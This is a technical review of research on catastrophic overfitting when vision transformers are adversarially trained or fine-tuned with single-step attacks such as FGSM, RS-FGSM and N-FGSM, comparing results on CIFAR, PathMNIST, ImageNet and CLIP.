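In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022), Li, Liu and colleagues trained a Compact Vision Transformer, a design meant for small datasets, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. At ε = 8, where plain FGSM leaves a ResNet-18 with no robustness, the transformer gained robustness smoothly throughout training. At ε = 16, its robust accuracy fluctuated more but did not collapse. They plot these runs but give no exact accuracies.

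They suspected that two features of transformers help. The first is that a transformer's patches don't overlap, so each pixel contributes to only one. The first layer of a ResNet-18 slides a window of 3 by 3 pixels across the image one pixel at a time, so most pixels contribute to nine overlapping windows. The second feature is the activation function, which the network applies to each unit's output. Convolutional networks usually use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Transformers usually use GELU, whose slope changes gradually.

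To test these ideas, Li and colleagues gave a convolutional network (a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18) each feature in turn. They increased the stride of the first layer, which is the number of pixels the window moves at a time, from 1 to 2 or 3. Separately, they replaced ReLU with smooth functions, and got the best results from a form of softplus with an adjustable constant a:

$$s_a(z)=\frac{1}{a}\log\left(1+e^{az}\right),\qquad 0<s_a''(z)\le\frac{a}{4}$$

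This function is almost identical to ReLU when a is large, and its slope changes more slowly as a decreases. Training became steadier with smaller values of a, and they settled on a = 2, which limits the second derivative to 0.5. The steadier training fits the local-linearity explanation, because the input gradient can jump when a perturbation switches a ReLU unit on or off, whereas a smooth function changes it gradually.

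All the robust accuracies below are for the last checkpoint under PGD-50-10.

| PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | – | 0.0% | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, stride 2 | 83.1% | 47.2% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, softplus | 74.9% | 47.0% | 35.2% | 25.2% |
| FGSM, stride 2 and softplus | 82.1% | 49.8% | – | – |
| FGSM, penalty on first-layer weights | 81.7% | 46.9% | 59.3% | 25.1% |
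| PGD-10 | 82.6% | 51.9% | – | – |

At ε = 8, either change alone prevented the collapse, and the two together came within about two points of PGD-10. At ε = 16, the larger stride no longer helped, although the transformer had not collapsed at that budget. Separate patches therefore can't fully explain the transformer's stability.

Even at ε = 8, the evidence for separate patches is weaker than it appears, because the highest robust accuracy came from a stride of 2, which still leaves 3-by-3 windows overlapping. Only a stride of 3 removes the overlap. Robust accuracy may depend instead on how strongly the first layer passes on a perturbation. The penalty in the table targets this directly, and it worked at both budgets. This explanation also agrees with the earlier finding that early layers distort first in a collapse.

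The evidence for smooth activations is stronger, but it isn't specific to GELU. Li and colleagues found that training was less stable with GELU than with ELU, another smooth function.

### Where a small transformer collapses

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* shows more precisely how the transformer's stability depends on ε. It reports results for ViT-Small, a smaller version of ViT-B/16, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at four values of ε. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-50-10 and averaged over three runs.

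| ε | Plain FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 | 17.8% | 18.8% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.4% | 16.0% |
| 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

In the same paper, a PreActResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM was not robust at any of these budgets. With RS-FGSM it was robust at ε = 8 but not at 12, and with N-FGSM it was robust up to 16 but not at 32. The transformer therefore tolerated larger budgets than the PreActResNet-18 with plain FGSM and RS-FGSM. With N-FGSM, both networks lost robustness somewhere between 16 and 32.

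The result for plain FGSM at ε = 16 conflicts with Li and colleagues' result at the same budget. Their transformer had a different design, and they trained it for 110 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.1. The ViT-Small runs lasted 30 epochs, and the learning rate rose to 0.2 halfway through. The difference in design or in training schedule could explain the conflict.

With plain FGSM at ε = 16, the ViT-Small may have learned almost nothing, since its clean accuracy averaged only 14.3%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. However, a network that gave every image the same label would keep 10% robust accuracy, because no attack could change its answer. The ViT-Small's accuracy against PGD was zero in all three runs, so it misclassified every image under that attack. This looks like a collapse, but it isn't certain without the accuracy against FGSM.

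### Larger transformers on ImageNet

In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained nineteen transformers from five families on ImageNet with RS-FGSM. The families included ViT, Swin, CaiT (24 or 36 blocks in these experiments) and LeViT (a hybrid with convolutional layers). The main survey used ε = 2, a small budget by CIFAR-10 standards.

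The survey can serve as a baseline for fine-tuning only if its networks started from random weights. Wu and colleagues mention no pretrained weights, and they trained for 300 epochs with a schedule modelled on those of Swin and DeiT, a widely used recipe for training transformers on ImageNet. This strongly suggests random initialization. Teymourian and colleagues cite the study as work on transformers with pretraining, but nothing in the described training setup supports this.

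Within the CaiT, LeViT and ViT families, larger networks were not always more robust. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD-100 for networks trained and tested at the same ε. The last two columns are for attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT), Wu and colleagues' variant.

| Network | Parameters | RS-FGSM, ε = 2 | RS-FGSM, ε = 4 | AGAT, ε = 2 | AGAT, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
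| CaiT-XXS24 | 12.0M | 54.3% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 31.4% |
| CaiT-XXS36 | 17.3M | 55.4% | 34.3% | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CaiT-S36 | 68.2M | 52.8% | 32.8% | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| LeViT-128 | 7.8M | 44.9% | 32.1% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| LeViT-256 | 11.0M | 46.9% | 33.6% | 47.1% | 33.1% |
| LeViT-384 | 39.0M | 46.1% | 31.0% | 48.6% | 33.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.1M | 48.3% | 31.2% | 48.5% | 31.0% |
| ViT-Small | 22M | 49.4% | 33.8% | 48.9% | 33.4% |
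| ViT-Base | 86M | 50.1% | 33.4% | 51.1% | 34.8% |

With RS-FGSM, the largest network in a family scored at most 2.6 points below the next largest, and ViT-Base scored slightly above ViT-Small at ε = 2. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues report 49.3% for ViT-Base, which would put it just below ViT-Small. None of these final accuracies is close to zero.

Wu and colleagues describe the problems of the large networks as catastrophic overfitting, but much of what they report doesn't seem to fit that description. CaiT-S36's accuracy declined gradually after a certain point in training and still finished at 52.8%, which is more like robust overfitting, although we would need its accuracy on the training images to tell which it was. The large Swin-B trained steadily, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its restricted attention windows.

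Stronger evidence of a collapse comes from a separate experiment, in which Wu and colleagues repeated RS-FGSM training three times without changing anything. Training was very unstable, and accuracy occasionally fell to zero. But they don't report accuracy against the training attack for these runs, so the network may have failed to train in some other way.

### Dropping patches to stabilize training

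Wu and colleagues found a way to steady training while trying to make it faster. A transformer can process any number of patches, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to that number, so they dropped a random share of the patches during training but kept them all for testing. Training became faster and steadier. Randomly disabling part of the attention output, a form of dropout, also steadied training but saved no computation. Wu and colleagues conclude that both methods help by regularizing the network, which means limiting how closely it can fit its training data.

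Randomly dropping enough patches to save about 40% of the computation reduced ViT-Base's robust accuracy at ε = 2 from 50.1% to 36.8%, and ViT-Tiny's from 48.3% to 31.2%. Attacks rely on estimates of how each pixel affects the loss, which can't be computed for pixels in a dropped patch.

In each attention layer, AGAT adds up the attention weight each patch receives from all the others and keeps the patches with the highest totals. In a 12-block ViT, it keeps 90% at each layer, so only about 31% remain by the last layer. Most of the dropped patches show background. With AGAT, training ViT-Base took 56 hours instead of 86, and robust accuracy rose by about a point at both budgets.

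AGAT helped the large networks more than the small ones. With AGAT, robust accuracy increased with size in the LeViT and ViT families at both budgets, which it did not do with RS-FGSM alone. This supports the view that the larger networks had been fitting the training data too closely. CaiT-S36 still had lower robust accuracy than the smaller CaiT model, so this kind of regularization doesn't fully solve the problem.

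### A clear collapse on tissue images

Teymourian and colleagues provide the clearest case of a transformer collapsing when trained from scratch. They trained ViT-Small at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and PathMNIST (small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes). For comparison, they report results for a convolutional network, PreActResNet-18, on the same data, averaged over three runs.

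| Dataset | Training | ViT-Small, clean | ViT-Small, FGSM | ViT-Small, PGD-10 | PreActResNet-18, FGSM | PreActResNet-18, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 38.04% | 25.41% | 25.39% | 69.65% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 42.71% | 26.55% | 26.26% | 53.32% | 47.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 23.01% | 11.37% | 11.31% | 63.93% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | RS-FGSM | 26.84% | 12.47% | 12.29% | 55.02% | 0.00% |
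| PathMNIST | FGSM | 56.96% | 82.40% | 8.15% | 80.81% | 1.94% |
| PathMNIST | RS-FGSM | 45.85% | 74.16% | 8.22% | 86.96% | 1.72% |
| PathMNIST | PGD-2 | 74.28% | 49.89% | 46.94% | 55.27% | 47.50% |

On both CIFAR datasets, FGSM and PGD-10 reduced the single-step-trained transformer's accuracy by almost the same amount, so it had not collapsed. The convolutional network collapsed in three of the four CIFAR settings. On PathMNIST, the transformer trained with FGSM correctly classified 82.40% of FGSM images, but only 56.96% of clean images and 8.15% of PGD-10 images. Two other methods in the comparison scored exactly 18.64% on every test, as a network does when it puts every image in one class, so always giving the same answer would have scored higher on PGD-10 images than the transformer did.

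Methods that often protect convolutional networks did not protect the transformer on PathMNIST. With N-FGSM, its accuracy was 20.43% under PGD-10 but only 7.47% under AutoAttack. With GradAlign, the figures were 26.66% and 11.34%, and clean accuracy was just 32.31%. SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, adapts the step size to the estimated curvature of the loss and did better, with 34.25% and 25.74%. Training with PGD-2 gave 43.09% under AutoAttack, so a transformer can become robust on this dataset.

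Teymourian and colleagues suggest that transformers are less prone to collapse, but call for further investigation. The ViT-Small results in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* support this, as do Teymourian and colleagues' own results on CIFAR, but not those on PathMNIST. They also point out that gradients stayed closely aligned while the transformers trained, but they say this alignment drops sharply in a collapse, so the observation can hardly apply to the PathMNIST runs.

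### Why the results differ

ε clearly matters when everything else stays the same, since ViT-Small survived plain FGSM at 12 and failed at 16. It is a poor guide across datasets, though. Wu and colleagues saw instability on ImageNet with much smaller budgets than the compact transformer survived on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be image size. A 224-by-224 colour image has 49 times as many pixel values as a 32-by-32 one, so a full perturbation with the same ε is √49 = 7 times as long. In that sense, ε = 2 on ImageNet corresponds to ε = 14 on CIFAR-10. Length alone does not determine whether a network collapses, as N-FGSM shows, but it makes the ImageNet budgets look less mild.

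Network size probably contributes too. Li and colleagues found that RS-FGSM at ε = 8 gave a PreActResNet-18 45.4% robust accuracy but left the much larger WideResNet-34-10 with none, and the ImageNet results for CaiT and LeViT fit this pattern. But size can't explain why the same ViT-Small collapsed on PathMNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

The dataset is a better explanation for that difference, because convolutional networks also do poorly on PathMNIST. A PreActResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM reached 43.95% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 1.90% on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty to finer textures, classes that lie closer together and unequal class sizes. An overly high learning rate is probably not the cause, since their peak rate was lower on PathMNIST (0.05) than on CIFAR-10 (0.2).

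The transformers may have avoided catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR because they had learned so little. ViT-Small reached 72.95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained without attacks, compared with 92.94% for PreActResNet-18, and only 38.04% when trained with FGSM. The FGSM-trained transformer's accuracies under FGSM and PGD-10 differed by two images in 10,000, whereas a PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 was nearly four points less accurate under PGD-10 than under FGSM. The transformer's loss must have been almost linear within the perturbation budget, so a multi-step attack could do little more damage than a single step. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found that curvature rises as a network learns to combine different kinds of feature, and an underfitted transformer may never reach that stage.

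The other datasets fit this pattern. ViT-Small learned PathMNIST much better, reaching 80.85% clean accuracy after ordinary training, and it collapsed under adversarial training. The ImageNet transformers, with clean accuracies between 64% and 74% after RS-FGSM training, were sometimes unstable. But underfitting does not always prevent collapse, since ViT-Small lost all its robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16 even though it could barely classify clean images.

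How well a transformer fits also depends on the training recipe. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained XCiT-S, another transformer, on ImageNet at ε = 4. The usual recipe for transformers, with heavy data augmentation, gave 28.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50. A recipe with light augmentation, stronger weight decay and a gradual increase in ε at the start of training raised XCiT-S's robust accuracy by about 13 points. Throughout training, attacks with few steps were more effective against XCiT-S trained this way than against a convolutional network or a transformer trained with the usual recipe.

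That last result is encouraging for attacks that need little compute, but Debenedetti and colleagues did not test for single-step collapse. Their advice is also in tension with the ImageNet findings on stability. Removing heavy augmentation made their transformers more robust, while Wu and colleagues stabilized single-step training by adding regularization. A recipe that helps a transformer fit its training images may therefore also make single-step training more likely to collapse.

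To separate fit from the other factors, an experiment would have to keep the architecture, dataset and ε fixed and vary only how well the transformer fits the data. Starting from pretrained weights comes close to this, because they let a transformer fit CIFAR-10 far better than random weights do. The transformer's stability when trained from scratch at ε = 8 may therefore not carry over to fine-tuning.

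## Fine-tuning from ordinarily pretrained weights

Ordinary pretraining gives a vision transformer little robustness, but it makes robustness much easier to learn afterwards. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained two ViT-B networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8 for 40 epochs, one from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, the researchers shrank the patches from 16 by 16 pixels to 4 by 4.

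The network with random starting weights correctly classified only about 30% of the attacked training images. The pretrained network fitted the training images better, and its robust accuracy was about 20 points higher, or about 16 points higher under AutoAttack. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger set with 14 million images, gave slightly less robustness than pretraining on ImageNet-1K.

The network with random starting weights underfitted, as Zhao and Bagchi's had. Pretraining largely fixes this, but it could also cause a problem in single-step training, because a transformer that can fit strong adversarial examples may also be able to learn a shortcut that works only against a weak attack. Mo and colleagues used PGD-10 throughout, so they didn't test this.

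One of their experiments briefly comes close to single-step training. In perturbation random masking, they erase the perturbation on a random share of the patches before each PGD step, and reduce that share from 100% to zero over the first epochs. While the share is 100%, every step starts again from the unmodified image, so the ten steps together amount to one FGSM step of 2/255. ViT-B trained this way reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.1% without masking. A short period of very weak attacks therefore does no lasting harm to a pretrained transformer, at least if PGD-10 follows.

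### The Blacksmith experiment and its starting weights

The main evidence on single-step fine-tuning comes from *Blacksmith* (Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2023), which fine-tuned ViT-B for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds per setting. The paper introduces a training method of the same name, but it also tests the standard single-step attacks, and those results show whether fine-tuning can collapse.

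They don't name the weights they started from, and there seems to be no public code to check. They most likely used ordinarily pretrained weights, since they describe the procedure as fine-tuning and their PGD-2 network reached 90.0% clean accuracy at ε = 8, far more than transformers trained from random weights have reached on CIFAR-10 under attack. They also warn that their method will probably diverge unless the early blocks first gain some robustness, which robustly pretrained blocks would already have. This is still an inference, and the type of pretraining (with or without labels, on which dataset) remains unknown.

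The next table shows the results for the standard attacks. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-30-3 (30 steps, three random starts), and the number after each ± is the standard deviation over the three seeds. For every method, Salmani and colleagues used whichever of two learning-rate schedules worked better.

| Dataset | Training | Clean, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 12 | Robust, ε = 12 | Clean, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 |
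|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 39.4% | 9.93 ± 14.05% | 61.4% | 19.93 ± 14.1% | 33.1% | 16.43 ± 2.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 88.7% | 43.23 ± 0.93% | 46.8% | 18.03 ± 13.17% | 43.0% | 7.6 ± 10.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 67.9% | 31.4 ± 22.2% | 43.0% | 24.19 ± 5.03% | 37.0% | 21.28 ± 1.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 90.0% | 43.51 ± 0.13% | 84.3% | 30.47 ± 0.15% | 64.6% | 15.86 ± 11.17% |
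| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 50.0% | 16.43 ± 11.62% | 43.5% | 10.47 ± 7.42% | 15.9% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | RS-FGSM | 66.5% | 8.83 ± 10.52% | 58.9% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 63.3% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | N-FGSM | 54.1% | 15.64 ± 11.08% | 42.6% | 6.38 ± 8.68% | 39.9% | 11.69 ± 1.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 68.7% | 23.39 ± 0.14% | 62.7% | 15.5 ± 0.11% | 55.8% | 11.66 ± 0.1% |

### What the spreads reveal

Many of these averages describe no actual run. FGSM's 9.93 ± 14.05% on CIFAR-10 has a spread larger than its mean, which can't happen if three runs end up in roughly the same place. Suppose instead that a run either collapses to zero or finishes at some accuracy a. The mean and standard deviation (SD) are then:

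$$(a,0,0):\ \text{mean}=\frac{a}{3},\ \ \text{SD}=\frac{\sqrt2\,a}{3}\qquad\qquad (a,a,0):\ \text{mean}=\frac{2a}{3},\ \ \text{SD}=\frac{\sqrt2\,a}{3}$$

With one survivor, the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times the mean. With two survivors it is about 0.71 times the mean. For FGSM at ε = 8 the ratio is 14.05/9.93 = 1.41, so one seed finished near 29.8% and the other two at zero. Nothing else fits, because 1.41 is the highest ratio that three accuracies can have when none of them is negative. (These formulas divide by three when averaging the squared deviations. Some software divides by two, but then the ratios would be 1.73 and 0.87, and it is 1.41 and 0.71 that keep turning up in the results.)

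For N-FGSM at ε = 8, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 22.2/31.4 = 0.71, which fits two seeds near 47.1% and one at zero. Other combinations are possible, but each would need a seed above 47.1%, and no method averaged more than 44.5% with ViT-B at this budget. Even if one seed had reached 50%, another would have had to finish below 1%.

Small spreads are informative too. None of three values can lie more than 1.41 standard deviations from their mean, so all three N-FGSM seeds at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 must have finished between 19.6% and 23.0%. Applying the same reasoning to the whole table gives the number of seeds, out of three, that ended below 3% robust accuracy:

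| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| RS-FGSM | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PGD-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, 7 of 27 single-step runs on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 27 on CIFAR-100 lost nearly all their robustness, compared with 1 of 18 PGD-2 runs. The runs that kept their robustness were often good. N-FGSM's two surviving seeds on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 beat PGD-2 by more than three points, and on CIFAR-100 the surviving FGSM and N-FGSM seeds matched it. Someone who fine-tuned once and got a good network would have no reason to suspect that the next seed might lose nearly all its robustness.

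The results also contradict de Jorge and colleagues, who presented N-FGSM as avoiding catastrophic overfitting. But three seeds are too few to rank the methods. RS-FGSM avoided it in all three runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but a method that fails half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same.

### Collapse, or failure to learn?

Salmani and colleagues attribute the failures to catastrophic overfitting, but they don't report accuracy against the training attack, so half of the usual definition is unchecked. Clean accuracy is also a problem for this explanation, because it often fell in ViT-B, whereas in convolutional networks it usually holds steady or rises during a collapse. N-FGSM's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 was 67.93 ± 23.83%. If the two seeds that didn't fail had equal clean accuracy, it was about 85%, and the failed seed's was about 34%.

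Low clean accuracy has another possible cause. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights often ends with clean accuracy far below that of ordinary fine-tuning. This problem, called suboptimal transfer, can occur even at small perturbation budgets.

However, an underfitted network usually keeps some robustness. Teymourian and colleagues trained a ViT-Small from scratch with FGSM, and it reached 25% accuracy under PGD-10 with a clean accuracy of only 38%. The failed N-FGSM seed had about the same clean accuracy but no robustness, so underfitting can't be the whole explanation.

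Salmani and colleagues describe collapse as common among single-step methods at larger budgets, but the N-FGSM runs at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 did not collapse. They averaged 37.0% clean and 21.3% robust accuracy, and no seed's robust accuracy came near zero. Their problem is poor clean accuracy, and the networks look underfitted. N-FGSM may have avoided collapse here because the networks never learned the task well enough, as seems to happen with small transformers trained from scratch.

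The clearest case of collapse is RS-FGSM on CIFAR-100 at ε = 16. Its clean accuracy was 63.3%, over seven points higher than PGD-2's, but its robust accuracy was zero in every seed. Wong and colleagues' collapsed ResNet-18 showed the same combination. In principle, a network that never became robust could end with the same accuracies, since final accuracies don't show when robustness disappeared. Salmani and colleagues place the collapse of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 in epoch 8 of 30, along with a sudden change in how strongly the later blocks amplify perturbations.

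Together, these results make it likely that single-step fine-tuning from ordinary weights can collapse even at ε = 8. Zhao and Bagchi started from robust weights instead and found full fine-tuning with FGSM very stable at ε = 8, but not at ε = 16.

### The smaller transformer survived

Salmani and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-Small, which has about a quarter as many weights as ViT-B. N-FGSM was the only standard single-step method they tried on it.

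| Dataset | Training | Clean, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 81.0% | 45.76 ± 0.42% | 49.6% | 25.31 ± 0.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 86.2% | 41.74 ± 0.13% | 69.9% | 23.61 ± 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | N-FGSM | 57.5% | 23.85 ± 0.35% | 39.1% | 13.58 ± 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 62.3% | 19.9 ± 0.07% | 50.7% | 11.35 ± 0.16% |

The results vary very little between seeds, so no seed collapsed. N-FGSM was more robust than PGD-2 in all four settings but had lower clean accuracy, which Salmani and colleagues attribute to its stronger noise.

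A transformer can fit CIFAR-10 well without collapsing during single-step adversarial training. Teymourian and colleagues trained ViT-Small from random weights, using N-FGSM at ε = 8, and it reached 36.6% clean accuracy without collapsing. The fine-tuned ViT-Small did not collapse either, and it reached 81.0%, which is strong evidence that it was pretrained. So a good fit is not sufficient for collapse, though it may be necessary in some cases.

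Size could be the missing factor. Wu and colleagues had also found large transformers less stable than small ones when training with RS-FGSM on ImageNet. With PGD-10, however, Mo and colleagues got 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack from ViT-B and 46.4% from ViT-Small, so the disadvantage of size appears only with the weaker training attack. That would make sense if larger networks more easily learn a response to one particular kind of perturbation, but nobody has tested this directly. The two networks may also have had different pretraining, and ViT-Small might well have collapsed if trained with FGSM or RS-FGSM.

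### How Blacksmith works

Salmani and colleagues designed Blacksmith to get the stability of a two-step attack with the compute of one step. It relies on every block in ViT-B having inputs and outputs of the same shape, which most convolutional networks lack. The classification head can therefore take the output of any block, and an attack can skip the rest of the network.

For each batch of images, Blacksmith picks at random between two operations. "Hammering" is ordinary single-step training of all twelve blocks. "Forging" uses a two-step attack on a shortened network:

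1. Add random noise to the images (the amount is a setting, and can be zero).
2. Pass them through the first seven blocks, then straight into the classification head.
3. Compute the gradient through those seven blocks and take a step of half the usual length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, starting from the perturbed images.
5. Pass the finished images through the network, and update only the patch embedding and the first six blocks.

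The attack goes through seven blocks, although only six are updated, because the head uses a single vector, the class token. If the attack stopped after block six, that block's outputs for the image patches would have no effect on it. In block seven, attention feeds those outputs into the class token, so they can affect the attack.

Blacksmith forges 66% of batches in the first half of training and 33% in the second. The higher initial rate gives the early blocks some robustness before single-step training takes over. A constant rate of 33% worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, with robust accuracy of 21.4% compared with 22.0% for the changing rate. On CIFAR-100, the constant rate gave 6.7% and the changing rate 11.2%.

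Two trips through seven blocks are about as much work as one trip through twelve. Forging also saves some time by not computing weight gradients for the last six blocks. On an NVIDIA P100 GPU, a full run on CIFAR-10 took the following times:

| Training | Time | Relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.98 hours | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | 3.97 hours | 1.00 |
| Blacksmith | 3.93 hours | 0.99 |
| PGD-2 | 5.53 hours | 1.39 |
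| PGD-10 | 17.68 hours | 4.45 |

Blacksmith did not collapse at any budget on either dataset. The next table includes a second version, which uses RS-FGSM for hammering, but Salmani and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for the plain version.

| Dataset and ε | Plain, clean | Plain, PGD-30-3 | Plain, AutoAttack | RS version, clean | RS version, PGD-30-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 88.7% | 42.1% | 40.5% | 87.4% | 44.5% |
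| CIFAR-10, 16 | 72.5% | 22.0% | 16.8% | 66.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 68.3% | 22.3% | 21.0% | 66.5% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | 52.3% | 11.2% | 8.3% | 48.1% | 12.5% |

AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by less than two points at ε = 8, so gradient masking doesn't explain the good results there. At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 the drop is over five points, so PGD-30-3 somewhat overestimates robustness. Salmani and colleagues didn't test the other methods with AutoAttack, saying they had collapsed. But PGD-2 had not collapsed at ε = 8, and neither had RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10, so it is hard to tell how Blacksmith would compare with them under a stronger attack.

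PGD-2 is also a fairly weak baseline. Trained with PGD-10, Mo and colleagues' ViT-B reached 48.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 even without their extra data augmentation, nearly eight points more than Blacksmith. The two studies used different training recipes, so the training attack may not account for the whole gap, but a developer who has enough compute for PGD-10 has little reason to use Blacksmith.

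It isn't clear why Blacksmith works. Salmani and colleagues focused on the early blocks because they expected later blocks to have difficulty correcting a perturbation that had already passed through the early ones. That fits the finding that early layers distort first in a collapse. But Blacksmith also varies the attack from batch to batch, and gives hammering and forging separate optimizers and learning-rate schedules. Salmani and colleagues don't report an experiment that alternates FGSM with PGD-2 through the whole network, which would show whether the focus on early blocks is responsible for the benefit.

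### No replication, and little evidence from CLIP

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the ViT-B experiment, so the main evidence that ordinary pretraining doesn't prevent the collapse is a single paper with three seeds per setting and unspecified starting weights.

CLIP would be an obvious place to look for more examples. OpenAI trained its two networks, one for images and one for text, to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings (vectors that represent their content). To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The image encoder is often a vision transformer, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes CLIP as highly vulnerable to small pixel changes, so its weights count as ordinary here.

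Researchers do fine-tune CLIP's image encoder adversarially, but usually with multi-step attacks. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, describe two common methods. TeCoA attacks the classification loss, computed from the similarity between the image and the class phrases. FARE uses no labels and tries to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to the one that the original encoder g₀ gives the unmodified image:

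$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|g_0(x)-g(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

FARE finds the perturbation with PGD. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also writes its attack as a series of projected steps.

Plain FGSM would not work with FARE. At the start of fine-tuning, g is identical to g₀, so the loss at the unmodified image is zero, its minimum, and so is the gradient. FGSM would return no perturbation, the loss would stay at zero, and the weights would never change. A single-step version of FARE would need a random start, as in RS-FGSM or N-FGSM. No published work seems to have tried this, or to have fully fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder with any standard single-step attack.

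The nearest experiment comes from Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They freeze CLIP's weights and train small additional matrices in both encoders, using at most 16 images per class. Between weight updates, they update the perturbation from one to ten times. A single update is still not FGSM, since the perturbation carries over from the previous round and each step follows the gradient itself, not just its sign. With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, they got these accuracies on ImageNet:

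| Perturbation updates per weight update | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 73.4% | 14.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 72.0% | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 46.9% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 54.7% | 57.6% |

Training with a single update gives far less robustness against PGD than training with two, but accuracy under PGD does not fall close to zero. When Ghiasvand and colleagues went from 4 to 16 images per class with a single update, accuracy under FGSM rose from 40.6% to 44.4% while accuracy under PGD fell from 37.7% to 30.2%. This is the one hint of catastrophic overfitting, which moves the two accuracies in the same directions but much further. With two updates both accuracies rose, and on Caltech, a smaller set of object photographs, both rose even with one.

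This is weak evidence. With two or more updates, the ImageNet networks do better under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Either the two attacks had different settings or misleading gradients weakened PGD. Ghiasvand and colleagues also report results from the checkpoint that did best on validation images, which could hide a collapse late in training.

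## Fine-tuning from robustly pretrained weights

In the most direct study of single-step fine-tuning from robustly pretrained weights, Zhao and Bagchi found that plain FGSM, with no random start and no penalty, stayed stable at ε = 4 and ε = 8 on all five of their datasets. It came close to the robustness of PGD-7 in about a quarter of the time. These results are very different from those obtained with ordinary weights. Work on single-step training in general still treats catastrophic overfitting as a serious problem, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it a central obstacle.

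### The design

Zhao and Bagchi downloaded their Swin-B and ViT-B/16 networks from ARES 2.0, a public collection of robust models. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the networks' pretraining on ImageNet, which used PGD-3, a multi-step attack, at ε = 4. The networks were therefore first trained against single-step attacks during fine-tuning.

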